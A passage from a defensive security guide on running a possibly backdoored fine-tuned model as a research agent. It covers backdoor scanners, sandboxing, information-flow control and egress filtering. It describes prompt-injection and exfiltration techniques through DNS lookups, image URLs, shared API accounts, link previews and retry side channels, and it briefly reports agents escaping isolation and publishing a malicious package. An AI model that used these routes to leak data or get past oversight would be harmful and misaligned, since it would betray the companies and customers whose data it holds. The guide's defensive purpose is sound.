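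The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by score and graded the top ten on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order gets 0.01 to 0.02. The grades for eight backdoored models ranged from 0.30 to 0.74. One of the lower grades, 0.32, was for a backdoor that required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask about policy. Of the eight backdoors, this is the most similar to Zhang and Pei's combinations of words, so those might also be relatively hard to find.

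The prompts may have made the task easier. An AI model wrote them without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The research assistant's company could instead use its analysts' past questions, which are likely to include topics an attacker would choose.

Someone still has to interpret the ranking, because the method also responds to political censorship and to deliberate underperformance on tests. A high score for questions about Chinese politics need not mean that anyone planted a backdoor. The method has held up better than Khilar's against an attacker who knows about it. Haselhorst and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep their activations close to those of the public model, and found that this could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. They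 tried only one natural form of this attack, so another might succeed.

The training takes about as much computing as a short round of fine-tuning, so a company that already fine-tunes models could run it. However, the backdoors in these tests changed what a model wrote, so a company would need to include tool descriptions and realistic tool results in the prompts to test an agent properly.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

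Most downloaded models are probably clean, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose, for illustration, 1% of candidate models contain a Lazarus edit, though nobody knows the real figure. Of 1,000 models, 10 would be edited and 990 clean. The Lazarus detector would flag about 9 of the edited models and 96 of the clean ones, so a flag would be correct about 9% of the time. It would pass about 895 models, of which roughly one would be edited, so a pass would lower the probability of an edit from 1% to about 0.1%.

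In general, if $b$ is the share of edited models, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged model is edited is

$$P(\text{edited} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

The starting share makes a large difference.

| Share of candidates with a Lazarus edit | Chance that a flag is correct | Chance of an edit after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
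| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 51% | 1% |

The reliability of a flag also depends on the detector's false-positive rate, which is poorly known. If 1% of scanned models had been tampered with, a flag would be correct about 31% of the time at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 3% of the time at a rate of 26%. GPT-6 Astra's audits wrongly flagged one of 103 clean models. At that rate and the same 1% share, its flags would be correct about 43% of the time, even though it missed more edits than the detector.

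A pass is evidence only against the kind of backdoor that the scan can detect. If another 1% of models had backdoors from poisoned training data, and the Lazarus detector could not distinguish these from clean models, the risk of such a backdoor would still be about 1% after a pass.

The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a high false-alarm rate. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 21%, because a scanner with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 models. At that rate, if 1% of models were backdoored and the scanner detected 88% of them, only about 4% of flagged models would be backdoored. The scanner also reports a candidate trigger, so the deployer can test a flagged model by putting the trigger in front of new prompts, in an isolated environment with invented data, and checking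 whether the model does anything harmful.

False alarms create much more work for a hub than for a company choosing one model. A hub with a million clean models would have to investigate about 97,000 flags from the Lazarus detector. The research assistant's company could choose another fine-tune if its first choice got a flag, and it would be unlucky to reject two clean ones in a row. But running more scans on each model makes a false alarm more likely. If three independent scans each had a false-positive rate of 10%, 27% of clean models would get at least one flag.

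### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

Better scanners may still miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no method can detect certain backdoors in a practical amount of time. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

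Their first result concerns a defender who can run a model but not look inside it. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, and the model behaves differently only when the input contains a signature made with the attacker's secret key. A tester without the key could run the model for years without seeing a difference. The attacker can add this check to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A defender who can look inside the model might still find the check.

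The other result covers a defender who has the architecture, the weights and even the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, which starts from a layer of random numbers and learns to combine that layer's outputs. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data, but chooses starting numbers that contain a hidden pattern. To distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, the defender would have to solve a problem that cryptographers assume is infeasible. According to Khilar, later researchers extended this kind of result to image models, and for one class of networks hid the backdoor even from a defender with unlimited computing power.

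These results do not show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. In Khilar's description, none of the proofs for a defender who has the weights covers a model that generates text. Those proofs also assume that the attacker can construct the weights freely, which gives the attacker more control than poisoning training data alone.

For that weaker attacker, Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that someone with the weights should be able to reconstruct any trigger that training can install. A model that acquires a backdoor from poisoned examples must have learned to recognise the trigger from those examples. Cryptographers design signature checks so that nobody can learn to reproduce them from examples, so ordinary training could not install one. The argument is encouraging for scans of poisoned models, but it does not supply a practical method or cover an attacker who edits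 the weights directly.

The publisher of a fine-tune can do both, so the assumption about control fits the person deployers have most reason to worry about. Such a publisher probably doesn't currently need cryptography. Khilar and Haselhorst and colleagues have released their code. Defenders need it, but an attacker can also use it to test a backdoored model before uploading it.

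## Sandboxing the agent and separating its permissions

No scan can completely rule out a backdoor in a model, so a deployer also has to limit what a backdoored model could do. Isolation keeps the agent's software away from the rest of the company's systems. A leak through ordinary tool calls depends on which data and tools the agent can combine in one run, and separating permissions controls that combination.

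### Three things to isolate

The inference server loads the weights and turns prompts into text. The executor, the part of the harness that carries out tool calls, holds the passwords and keys the tools need. Some agents also write code, which becomes a separate program once something runs it.

The usual ways to isolate these components differ in how much they share with the host machine. A container gives a program its own view of files and networks but uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to memory, files and devices. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, while a separate machine shares no hardware with the host.

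| Component | Reasonable isolation | Main cost | What a breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | A container with no outbound network, or a separate machine for sensitive work | Little for a container; extra hardware for a separate machine | Every prompt and answer that passes through the server |
| Executor | A microVM or separate machine, with a different account for each tool | Setting up and maintaining the accounts | Everything its credentials can reach |
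| Code the model writes | A new microVM for each task | A short delay, and preparing an image with the right software | The files in the microVM; with a container, possibly the whole host |

The inference server is the easiest component to isolate because it doesn't need the internet. The main risk is a flaw in the serving software, like the one in llama-cpp-python. For the most sensitive work, Matsuoka recommends a hash-pinned model on an isolated network, with retrieval from internal sources only and a one-way export path that someone reviews. Matsuoka thinks this gives much stronger assurance than an unrestricted model from any source, however trusted. The research assistant could not work this way because it needs the web.

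The executor is the most valuable target, since it has credentials and network access. It should run separately from the inference server, so a flaw in one does not expose the other. The model can also attack the executor through the requests it writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares the executor to an operating system's kernel, which has to safely handle any request from a hostile program. For example, the research assistant's document search should reject a customer number that is really a file path.

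Default settings often leave gaps. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that many agent products sandbox only the shell tool, while add-ons and automatic scripts run outside the sandbox. Zenla and Huang, in *The Untrusted Tenant*, describe a similar problem in Kubernetes, a widely used container management system that gives each workload an access token by default. Workloads can often also reach the cloud address that issues further credentials. An agent can then gain access that nobody meant to give it, without exploiting any flaw.

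Code that the model writes needs the strongest isolation. Operating system restrictions cover every process, including those started by a permitted command, which a check on the tool call would miss. NVIDIA recommends a microVM or a full virtual machine, because code in a container can attack the host's kernel directly. gVisor is an intermediate option that puts a second kernel, written as ordinary software, between the program and the host. The delay that isolation adds is often small compared with the model's response time. Zenla and Huang put a microVM's start-up time at hundreds of milliseconds, though Zenla's company, Edera, sells isolation software. The research assistant has no tool for running code, and the simplest protection is not to add one.

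Strong barriers can still fail. Zeng and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents bypassed isolation controls during internal security tests and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for those tests, and a small fine-tuned model is much less capable than those agents. But a planted command can download an exploit written by a person, so the barrier has to withstand exploits the model couldn't write itself.

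### Least privilege for the research assistant

Least privilege means giving each component only the access that its task requires. The research assistant's document search can read the whole private collection, including the old setup note with the access key. Analysts need the customer profiles but not the note, so the company should narrow the account's access, remove the note and replace the key. It should also mount the collection read-only so that a backdoored model can't corrupt the profiles or hide instructions in them for a later run.

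If the assistant does need the shipment-tracking system that the key opens, a separate program called a credential broker can hold the key and use it on the model's behalf. When the model requests the status of shipment 4417, the broker checks that the request is allowed, adds the key, sends the request on and returns only the status. The key never enters the context, so the model cannot copy it into a web search. The model could still request the status of every shipment in turn, so Matsuoka recommends limits on the volume and rate of requests as well as on their content. Short-lived credentials reduce the damage if something does get out, because a token that expires when the session ends is of little use to someone who finds it in a log the next day.

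Each task should start in a fresh environment that the harness destroys afterwards, so that the next task cannot access its files and credentials. This does not clear the session memory, where the backdoors built by Dai and colleagues save their progress. The company also has to clear that memory or treat everything in it as private.

Human approval is best kept for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. At ten seconds each, approving the assistant's 2,000 daily searches would take someone about five and a half hours, and they would probably soon stop reading them. Each approval should cover only one action. NVIDIA advises against remembering approvals because a single legitimate one can enable later abuse. The person also needs to see the action's full arguments, since Zhang and Pei's attack succeeds when a user approves a search tool as a whole.

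### Why a sandbox does not stop a permitted tool

Even with all these precautions, the research assistant can still leak customer profiles, because it is allowed to both read them and search the web. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent can similarly leak sensitive data in a plausible email if the sandbox permits outgoing mail.

The company could instead forbid any single run from both reading private data and writing to an outside destination. The harness can enforce this by turning off the web search for the rest of the run once the document search has returned anything. The assistant can still look up an import rule and then find the customers it affects, but it can't search the web after finding the customers. The web search also has to stay off in later runs that load private material from memory.

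### Information-flow control, step by step

Information-flow control replaces the switch with labels that follow the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a version for agents that they built at Microsoft. In one form of the scheme, each piece of data has a label listing who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data keeps only the readers they have in common:

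$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

A tool call may send data out only if everyone who would receive it is an authorised reader:

$$\text{recipients} \subseteq \text{readers}(\text{data})$$

In the research assistant, this would work as follows:

1. An analyst asks which customers a new import rule will affect. By default, FIDES treats a user's question as public.
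2. The document search returns customer profiles labelled "analysts only". The harness adds them to the context, which now has the same label.
3. The model writes a web search. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced it, so the search gets the label of the whole context.
4. Before running the search, the harness compares the label with the recipients. The search company is not one of the analysts, so the harness blocks the call.

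The check ignores the wording of the search, so an attacker gains nothing by encoding or paraphrasing the data.

FIDES also uses integrity labels to mark data as trusted or untrusted. A web page is untrusted, and so is anything the model writes after reading it. Tools with serious consequences, such as one that makes bank transfers, accept only trusted requests. This is the main protection against prompt injection, because a hostile page can no longer cause a transfer.

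The drawback is that one restricted document limits everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES reduces the problem by storing restricted results in variables. The planner, the model that chooses the next action, sees only a variable's name and can pass that name to a tool. To get information about the contents, the planner can query a quarantined model, which has no tools and must respond in a fixed format. A yes-or-no response carries at most one bit, so a policy can restrict it less than free text.

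CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan before the agent reads any documents or web pages. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It passes untrusted text to a quarantined model, which returns a value. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and a policy function checks this record before every tool call.

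For the import question, the plan could first search the web for the rule, have the quarantined model extract the goods it covers, and then search the private documents for customers who import those goods. The policy would allow the web search because the planner wrote the query without seeing any customer profile.

The whole plan exists before any tool runs, so software can check it in advance. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, turns the plan into a map of every path it could take and tests rules against the map. The research assistant's rule could be

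$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{private read} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AG}\,\neg\,\text{outside write})$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path" and $\neg$ means "not". In words, once the plan has read private data, it never writes to an outside destination. The map includes some paths that would never occur in practice, so the check may reject safe plans.

### What survives if the planner is suspect

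FIDES and CaMeL were designed to defend against prompt injection, where the planner is trustworthy but might read hostile content. Costa and colleagues explicitly list the language model among the parts they trust. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a related design, excludes failures that arise in the model itself. If the weights are backdoored, private data is still mostly protected, but the integrity labels lose much of their value.

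Ordinary software does the confidentiality check by comparing labels, so the check works whatever the model's reasons for making the request. The best evidence comes from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). The paper defines a small programming language for agents and gives a computer-checked proof that labelled secrets cannot influence public outputs, apart from a limited leak through whether a run finishes. The proof holds however the model responds, even if it is backdoored, provided that each response depends only on the labelled conversation. A serving program that carried hidden state from one request to the next would break that condition.

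*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) also treats the model as untrusted. It proves that even a model under an attacker's complete control cannot make an outbound call that breaks the policy, unless an authority registered in advance has the power to approve it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also starts from the position that an agent's protections should hold whatever its model outputs, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do.

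Integrity labels are less effective because they track what the model has read, and a backdoor is in the model's weights. If an analyst's trusted question contains the trigger, FIDES would label the resulting malicious call as trusted. CaMeLoT counts any value written directly into the plan as trusted, so a backdoored planner could put the attacker's address there and pass the check.

Costa and colleagues note that a deployer could enforce only the integrity rule and assume that any disclosure from a trusted context is intentional. That assumption is unsafe with a suspect planner, so the deployer has to check the readers on every outbound call. Someone or something other than the planner has to decide whether to allow actions that do damage without leaking anything. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) divides the work among a planner that drafts actions, a gate that approves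 or rejects them, an executor that performs only approved ones, and an auditor that reviews the record.

A hostile planner can also exploit gaps in the label tracking. Garby and colleagues found two in CaMeL. In the first, a plan changes a variable only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, that step never runs, so CaMeL does not mark the variable as secret, yet its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. The second gap is in the loop that requests a new plan when one fails. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and CaMeL does not track this dependence between attempts. At one bit per attempt, 256 attempts could reveal the research assistant's access key. An honest planner is unlikely to write such plans by accident, but an attacker could train a model to write them.

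Retries could also help a hostile planner find a plan that passes, because CaMeLoT reports why a plan failed so that the planner can repair it. Girrens and Wang's design calls the planner once per request and stops if the plan fails. It also keeps the labels on results that the agent stores between requests. If a run saves a private customer profile on Monday, the profile is still labeled private when another run loads it on Tuesday. Keeping the labels should block the last step of the attack by Dai and colleagues.

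FIDES does not try to stop every indirect signal, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something. Kravchenko and colleagues likewise treat covert channels created by a malicious model as out of scope.

### The research assistant as two agents

A company can get most of this protection by splitting the research assistant in two instead of tracking labels through every step. The private agent talks to the analyst and can read the session memory and customer profiles, but has no outbound tool. The public agent can search the web but cannot access private data. Both can run on the same suspect weights, as long as they share no memory or files.

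The private agent requests a search by filling in a form with fields for the type of rule, country, product category and month. Each field accepts only values from a fixed list. Ordinary software checks the form and discards anything else, so the agent can't enter a name or a key. Kravchenko and colleagues use a similar format, which permits yes-or-no values, bounded numbers and fixed lists but no free text. The public agent writes its own searches from the form and returns what it finds.

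Suppose an analyst's question contains the trigger. The private agent can still collect the profiles, but it has no tool for fetching the attacker's address, and the form would reject an encoded string. The public agent could contact the attacker, but it receives only the form's contents. The private agent's choice of form values could still leak a little information, and the attacker's server might return hostile text that makes the private agent give a wrong answer. The chat window must not load images automatically, because the private agent could use the image requests to send data out.

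The analysts would lose some useful functions. The two agents could still answer the import question, because the public agent finds the rule and the private agent matches it to customers. The agents could not check the news for the company's ten largest customers, because that search needs the customers' names. If a supplier's contract contained an unusual clause, the private agent could request the rules on that product but could not search for the clause's wording. A question about a subject missing from the lists would get no web results.

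For these cases, the private agent could show a proposed search to the analyst, who could approve it or type a different one. If 10% of the 2,000 daily searches needed this and each review took 15 seconds, the analysts would spend a combined 50 minutes a day on it. The company can estimate its own percentage by going through a few weeks of past searches and counting those the form could not express.

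### Measured costs

Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks a GPT-4o agent completed with and without policy checks. They tested it on the four groups of tasks in AgentDojo, without any attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
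| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Hiding results in variables recovered some of the loss in three of the four task groups. In the travel tasks, the checks did not reduce the ordinary agent's performance, because the tools it needed could run after it had read untrusted data and the tasks never broke the confidentiality rule. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

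Even with better models, security policies still prevent agents from completing some tasks, because those tasks require exactly what the policies forbid. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. Without its policies, it completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the policies, it completed 37.5% with either model. Their own agent, which enforces its labels throughout, completed 65% to 75%, depending on the model, partly because its planner can declare some untrusted data trustworthy. That is reasonable with an uncompromised planner. A backdoored planner could misuse this ability, although they prove that such declarations cannot expose labelled secrets. Girrens and Wang report a similar drop for SPA, from 53% to 29% on AgentDojo and from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version in which tasks span several requests.

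APPA had the smallest loss in task completion. When it blocks a call, it offers the agent a permitted next step, such as requesting approval for that one call or reading a risky document in a temporary copy of the conversation. On 20 simulated business workflows, it completed 88% to 90% of tasks, compared with 90% to 92.5% for unprotected versions. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed the suggested next steps for one of the models, the rate fell to 35%. They designed both the workflows and the policies, so APPA may do less well on a company's real work.

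These experiments attacked the agents through what they read, not through their weights. Kravchenko and colleagues came closest to testing a hostile planner when they encouraged the model to obey instructions embedded in the material it read. No attack succeeded against APPA in 1,320 runs, about half of which used this setting. However, the runs repeated only 44 task designs, and a model trained to defeat the checks might get past them.

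The research assistant's company may also lose fewer tasks than the reported results suggest. Girrens and Wang attribute most of SPA's loss to integrity checks, which do little against a backdoored planner. A company concerned mainly with leaks could enforce only the confidentiality rule and lose only the tasks that need private data in an outbound request. This would increase the risk from prompt injection, which could still make an agent misuse any tool that changes records or spends money, but the research assistant has no such tools.

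## Restricting outbound connections

Egress filtering blocks all outbound network connections except those that a rule permits. It can stop a leak even when every check inside the harness has failed, because it acts on the connection regardless of the reason for it. The research assistant is hard to restrict this way because the company wants it to make about 2,000 outbound queries a day.

### Deny by default

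The basic rule is to deny all network traffic by default and permit only connections that are essential and approved. It appears in the catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and is reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5)*. Blocking only a list of forbidden destinations does little against an attacker who can register a new domain in minutes.

Companies usually enforce the rule with a proxy, a server that makes web requests on behalf of other programs. The firewall blocks every outbound connection from the agent's machines except those to the proxy, which checks each request against an allowlist. The restriction has to cover every process. In the coding agent Codex, for example, the destination rules also apply to scripts and any programs that a command starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

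Rules can restrict a web request's method as well as its destination. Methods include GET, which retrieves a page, and POST, which submits data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option that limits Codex to methods meant for reading. This would block ordinary file uploads but not the attack by Zhang and Pei, in which the model puts the stolen data in the address of a GET request.

A proxy cannot apply rules about methods, paths or accounts to an encrypted connection unless it decrypts the traffic. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, notes that Codex's read-only network mode turns off one type of proxy connection for this reason. A company can decrypt the traffic by installing its own certificate on the agent's machines, but the proxy can then read everything the agent sends, including passwords, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. A narrow tool avoids some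 of these problems. For example, the research assistant's model can supply only the search terms while the tool's own code adds the address, the method and the company's account, so the model never writes a web address.

### Other ways out

DNS lookups can carry data out, as they did in JFrog's gateway test. An attacker who owns a domain can have malicious code look up a name under it that begins with the stolen text. The company's DNS server has no record of the name, so it forwards the query, which eventually reaches the attacker's server. Each part of a name can hold 63 characters, so the research assistant's 43-character access key would fit in one lookup. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrated this method in ChatGPT's code execution environment, which blocked ordinary connections but allowed DNS lookups. OpenAI finished deploying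 a fix on 20 February 2026.

NVIDIA recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated trusted servers. Data can still get out if a trusted server forwards queries for any domain, because the forwarded queries can contain it. It is safer to let the agent's machines look up only internal names. The proxy can look up outside names after checking the destination against the allowlist.

Agents that write code often need to download packages, but public registries also accept uploads. The Anthropic model that published a malicious package during a security evaluation uploaded it to a real public registry. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex addresses this by running setup scripts with full internet access and then, by default, disconnecting before the agent starts work. A company can also keep a local mirror, an internal server with copies of approved packages. The mirror should fetch new packages on a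 schedule or when a person asks, so that the agent's requests never reach the internet.

Serving programs, harnesses and libraries may send their makers telemetry (reports of usage and crashes), which can contain private text. Codex's logs, for instance, can include users' prompts and the results of tool calls. The configuration that OpenAI (2026) published for its own staff sends these logs to a collector on the local machine. A deployer can likewise run its own collector and block every other telemetry address.

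The firewall around the agent does not cover the analyst's browser, which loads any images in an answer over its own connection. Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram also fetch links in messages to show a preview. PromptArmor warns that this can leak data in a link as soon as the agent replies, without anyone clicking it, and that the personal agent OpenClaw is exposed by default when people use it through Telegram. Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that programs that post to Slack can switch previews off.

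The research assistant's chat window should show links as plain text and load images only from the company's own server. It must apply these rules before the browser displays anything. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in which Microsoft 365 Copilot made images harmless only after it had finished writing its answer, when the browser had already requested them.

Email needs a list of permitted recipients, but that may not be sufficient either. Willison (2026) describes a case in which an agent's messages could include images hosted on outside servers, which leaked data when the user opened the message. Restricting the agent to plain-text email prevents this kind of leak.

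### Why an approved domain is not an approved recipient

An allowlist entry normally names a domain, but on many services anyone can open an account and receive data at that same domain. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* demonstrated the risk in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude could run code in a sandbox that by default allowed connections to a short list of domains, mostly for installing software packages. The list also included the address programs use to reach Anthropic's models. All customers share that address, and the key sent with a request determines which account receives the data.

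The researcher hid an instruction in a document. When a user asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to the attacker's account using the attacker's key. One upload could carry 30 MB. The upload complied with the allowlist because all traffic went to approved domains. Anthropic at first closed the report as out of scope, then said on 30 October that this had been a mistake. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that the same route turned up again in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a user's files.

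Data can also leave through an approved service that passes it on. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, the answer included an image whose address contained confidential details. The browser could load images only from approved domains, so a direct request to the attacker's server would have failed. However, one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched previews of outside addresses, so the browser sent the request to Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

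Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A year later, SearchLeak used the same trick with a different approved service, Bing's image search. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too. Varonis advises treating any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible leak. A redirect can have the same effect, so the proxy has to check every address in a redirect chain.

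All of these were demonstrations of prompt injection against clean models, but a backdoored model could write the same image address or upload command.

When the agent needs a service that outsiders also use, the most direct protection is to restrict its traffic to the company's account. Embrace The Red suggests that Anthropic's sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the account of the logged-in user. A deployer can do something similar by having the proxy remove any credentials the agent supplies and add the company's own. OpenAI restricts its employees' Codex logins to the company's workspace. Rules can also allow only specific paths, so that the agent can reach a service's search function but not its upload or preview function.

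Limits on size and rate help against bulk theft. Suppose the research assistant's proxy rejects any query longer than 200 characters. A 30 MB file encoded as text is about 40 million characters, so sending it would take 200,000 queries, as many as the assistant makes in 100 days. A size limit therefore protects the customer database much more than the access key, which still fits in one query.

### Web search

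A search query is outbound data, so a customer's name in a query has left the company even if only a reputable search company receives it. Opening a page is more dangerous because the page's owner sees the full address the agent requested.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit which addresses their assistants can open. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that lists of trusted sites are inadequate, partly because trusted sites can redirect elsewhere and partly because frequent warnings teach people to click through them. ChatGPT instead opens an address automatically only if an independent web crawler with no access to anyone's conversations has already seen that exact address. An address with a user's private details added is very unlikely to match. If an address doesn't match, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning.

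Anthropic's tool for fetching pages opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message asking AI assistants to spell out the user's name by following them. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

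Both rules would still apply if the weights were backdoored. They make data theft slower and harder but don't rule it out, because choosing between permitted pages can itself convey a little information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* similarly concludes that attacks have become more complex but the problem remains unsolved.

Neither rule covers the text of search queries. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, its Deep Research tool also checks searches for information from the conversation, and either asks the user to confirm the search or blocks it. This check has to recognise the private information in a query, so a deployer who doubts that it can may prefer to change where the queries go.

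| Search option for the research assistant | What can still leak | What the analysts keep |
|---|---|---|
| Open search, with any page available | Anything in a query or page address, straight to an attacker's server | Everything, including today's news |
| A fixed set of live sources, such as customs authorities | Queries and addresses, to the operators of those sites and anyone they relay requests to | Current official rules, but little else |
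| A cached index kept by a search provider | Queries, to the provider only | Broad coverage, possibly missing recent changes |
| A cached index kept by the company | Nothing through search | The sources the company chose, as of the last update |
| No search | Nothing through search | Private documents only; analysts look up rules themselves |

A cached index holds copies of web pages, so an agent can read them without connecting to the original sites. Codex uses one by default, and OpenAI restricts its own staff's agents to cached search. Cached pages may be out of date. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the example of a software library that released an incompatible version yesterday, which the cache may not yet show. Live pages are current, but even a page on an approved domain may contain hostile instructions if someone has tampered with it. Cached pages can contain them too,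 though an attacker has less control over when the agent reads them.

Open search is a poor choice for a model that the company can't vouch for whenever private documents are in its context. Much of what the analysts need is in official publications, so an internal copy of these, refreshed nightly, could answer many questions without sending a query outside the company. The company could find out how many by running a month of past queries against the copy. The remaining questions could go to the public agent in the two-agent design, which can search more widely because it never sees the customer profiles.

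### Testing with planted markers

The best way to test whether a sandbox blocks outbound connections is to check for traffic at the receiving end. AWS advertised the sandbox mode of its code-running service for agents as providing "complete isolation with no external access". In BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), researchers ran a command inside the sandbox that tried to contact a server they controlled. The command appeared to fail with an error message, but the server's log showed that the DNS query had arrived.

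A company can test its own policy with harmless markers, such as random strings in invented customer records:

1. Make a different marker for each path, so that a leak can be traced to its source.
2. Set up places to receive the markers: a domain the company owns, with logs of web requests and name lookups; an outside mailbox; and a second account on each approved service.
3. On every machine the agent uses, run a script that tries to send the markers out by each path. A script is more reliable than asking the model, which might refuse or make a mistake.
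4. Ask each approved service that can fetch outside addresses to fetch one on the test domain.
5. Display an answer in the chat window with a link and an image whose addresses contain markers. Repeat this in every chat app and email program the analysts use.
6. Look for the markers at the receiving end, and check that the proxy logged each request it refused.
7. Confirm that ordinary searches and downloads still work.

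The second accounts are worth setting up because a marker that arrives in one shows that the policy allows a domain without controlling who receives data there, which is the weakness in the Claude case. A clean result covers only the paths the company tried, so the list of paths needs a new entry whenever the agent gets a new tool.

### How the policy decays

A test result can go out of date even if the customer changes nothing. BeyondTrust reported the AWS flaw in September 2025, and AWS deployed a fix on 1 November. By 17 November AWS had withdrawn the fix because of other problems, and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. It closed the path in April 2026, after BeyondTrust had published its findings. A customer who tested the sandbox in early November could have found the path closed and been exposed again within weeks.

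Settings can also interact unexpectedly. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration*, warns that giving Codex full access to the machine silently switches its search from cached pages to live ones. A developer who loosens the sandbox for a trusted project may not realise that this also changes the search.

Ready-made allowlists save time but tend to be broad. OpenAI's preset list for software development has about 70 domains, including github.com and google.com, where anyone can open an account. OpenAI also updates the list, so it may come to allow domains that a company using it hasn't reviewed. Copying only the entries that the agent needs takes longer at first but avoids both problems.

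Hasty exceptions are probably the most common reason outbound restrictions weaken over time. For example, an analyst with a deadline can't open a foreign ministry's website, so an administrator permits the entire hosting service it runs on. The exception remains after the analyst finishes the report. The NIST control in Aerospace Corporation's *SC-7(4)* requires recording each exception's business need and duration, and regularly reviewing exceptions to remove those that are no longer justified. An expiry date enforced by the proxy is more dependable than a reminder to review.

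Government guidance described by Cybersecurity Dive lists network egress among the actions that may need a person's approval because mistakes can do serious harm. Requests for new destinations, unlike individual searches, should be rare enough for someone to examine each one. Someone other than the analyst waiting for access should approve the request and run the marker test on the new destination before the exception takes effect.

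## Monitoring queries, tool calls and internal activity

Network rules control where a request may go, but they don't detect whether a permitted search contains a customer's email address. Monitoring can catch some of these cases by recording what the agent does and checking it automatically, preferably before each call runs. The research assistant makes 2,000 queries a day, so a check is usable only if it raises few false alarms, and many published detectors raise too many.

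### What to log and who can change it

The harness should write a log entry before it runs each tool call. A useful entry contains:

- the full arguments, exactly as the tool receives them, and the destination, including any redirects
- the user's request, and the private documents and memories already in the context, which help a reviewer judge whether the call had a legitimate purpose
- hashes of the weights and chat template, plus the standing instructions, so that an investigator can replay the call
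- the result of each automatic check

If an entry and its context take up 100 kilobytes, the research assistant's log grows by 200 megabytes a day, which costs little to store. The version details are worth recording because, as Matsuoka notes, compromised weights, memories and harnesses need different repairs, so an investigator has to know which one was compromised.

The agent should have no control over the log beyond the arguments it writes. A command's output is also poor evidence of whether data was sent out. In the tests by Haryati and Zychlinski, the planted command printed a message after each piece of the secret it sent. In 5 of the 25 runs where the secret could leave, the message never appeared, because the command timed out waiting for a reply after the query had already gone out. In another test, the message appeared although the DNS server had refused the query. Haryati and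 Zychlinski therefore judged every run by the DNS server's log.

The company should keep one log at the harness and another at the proxy and DNS server. Both should go to a machine where the agent's accounts can't change or delete entries. If the proxy log shows a request with no matching tool call, some program is bypassing the harness. The logs will contain customer profiles, so few people should be able to read them.

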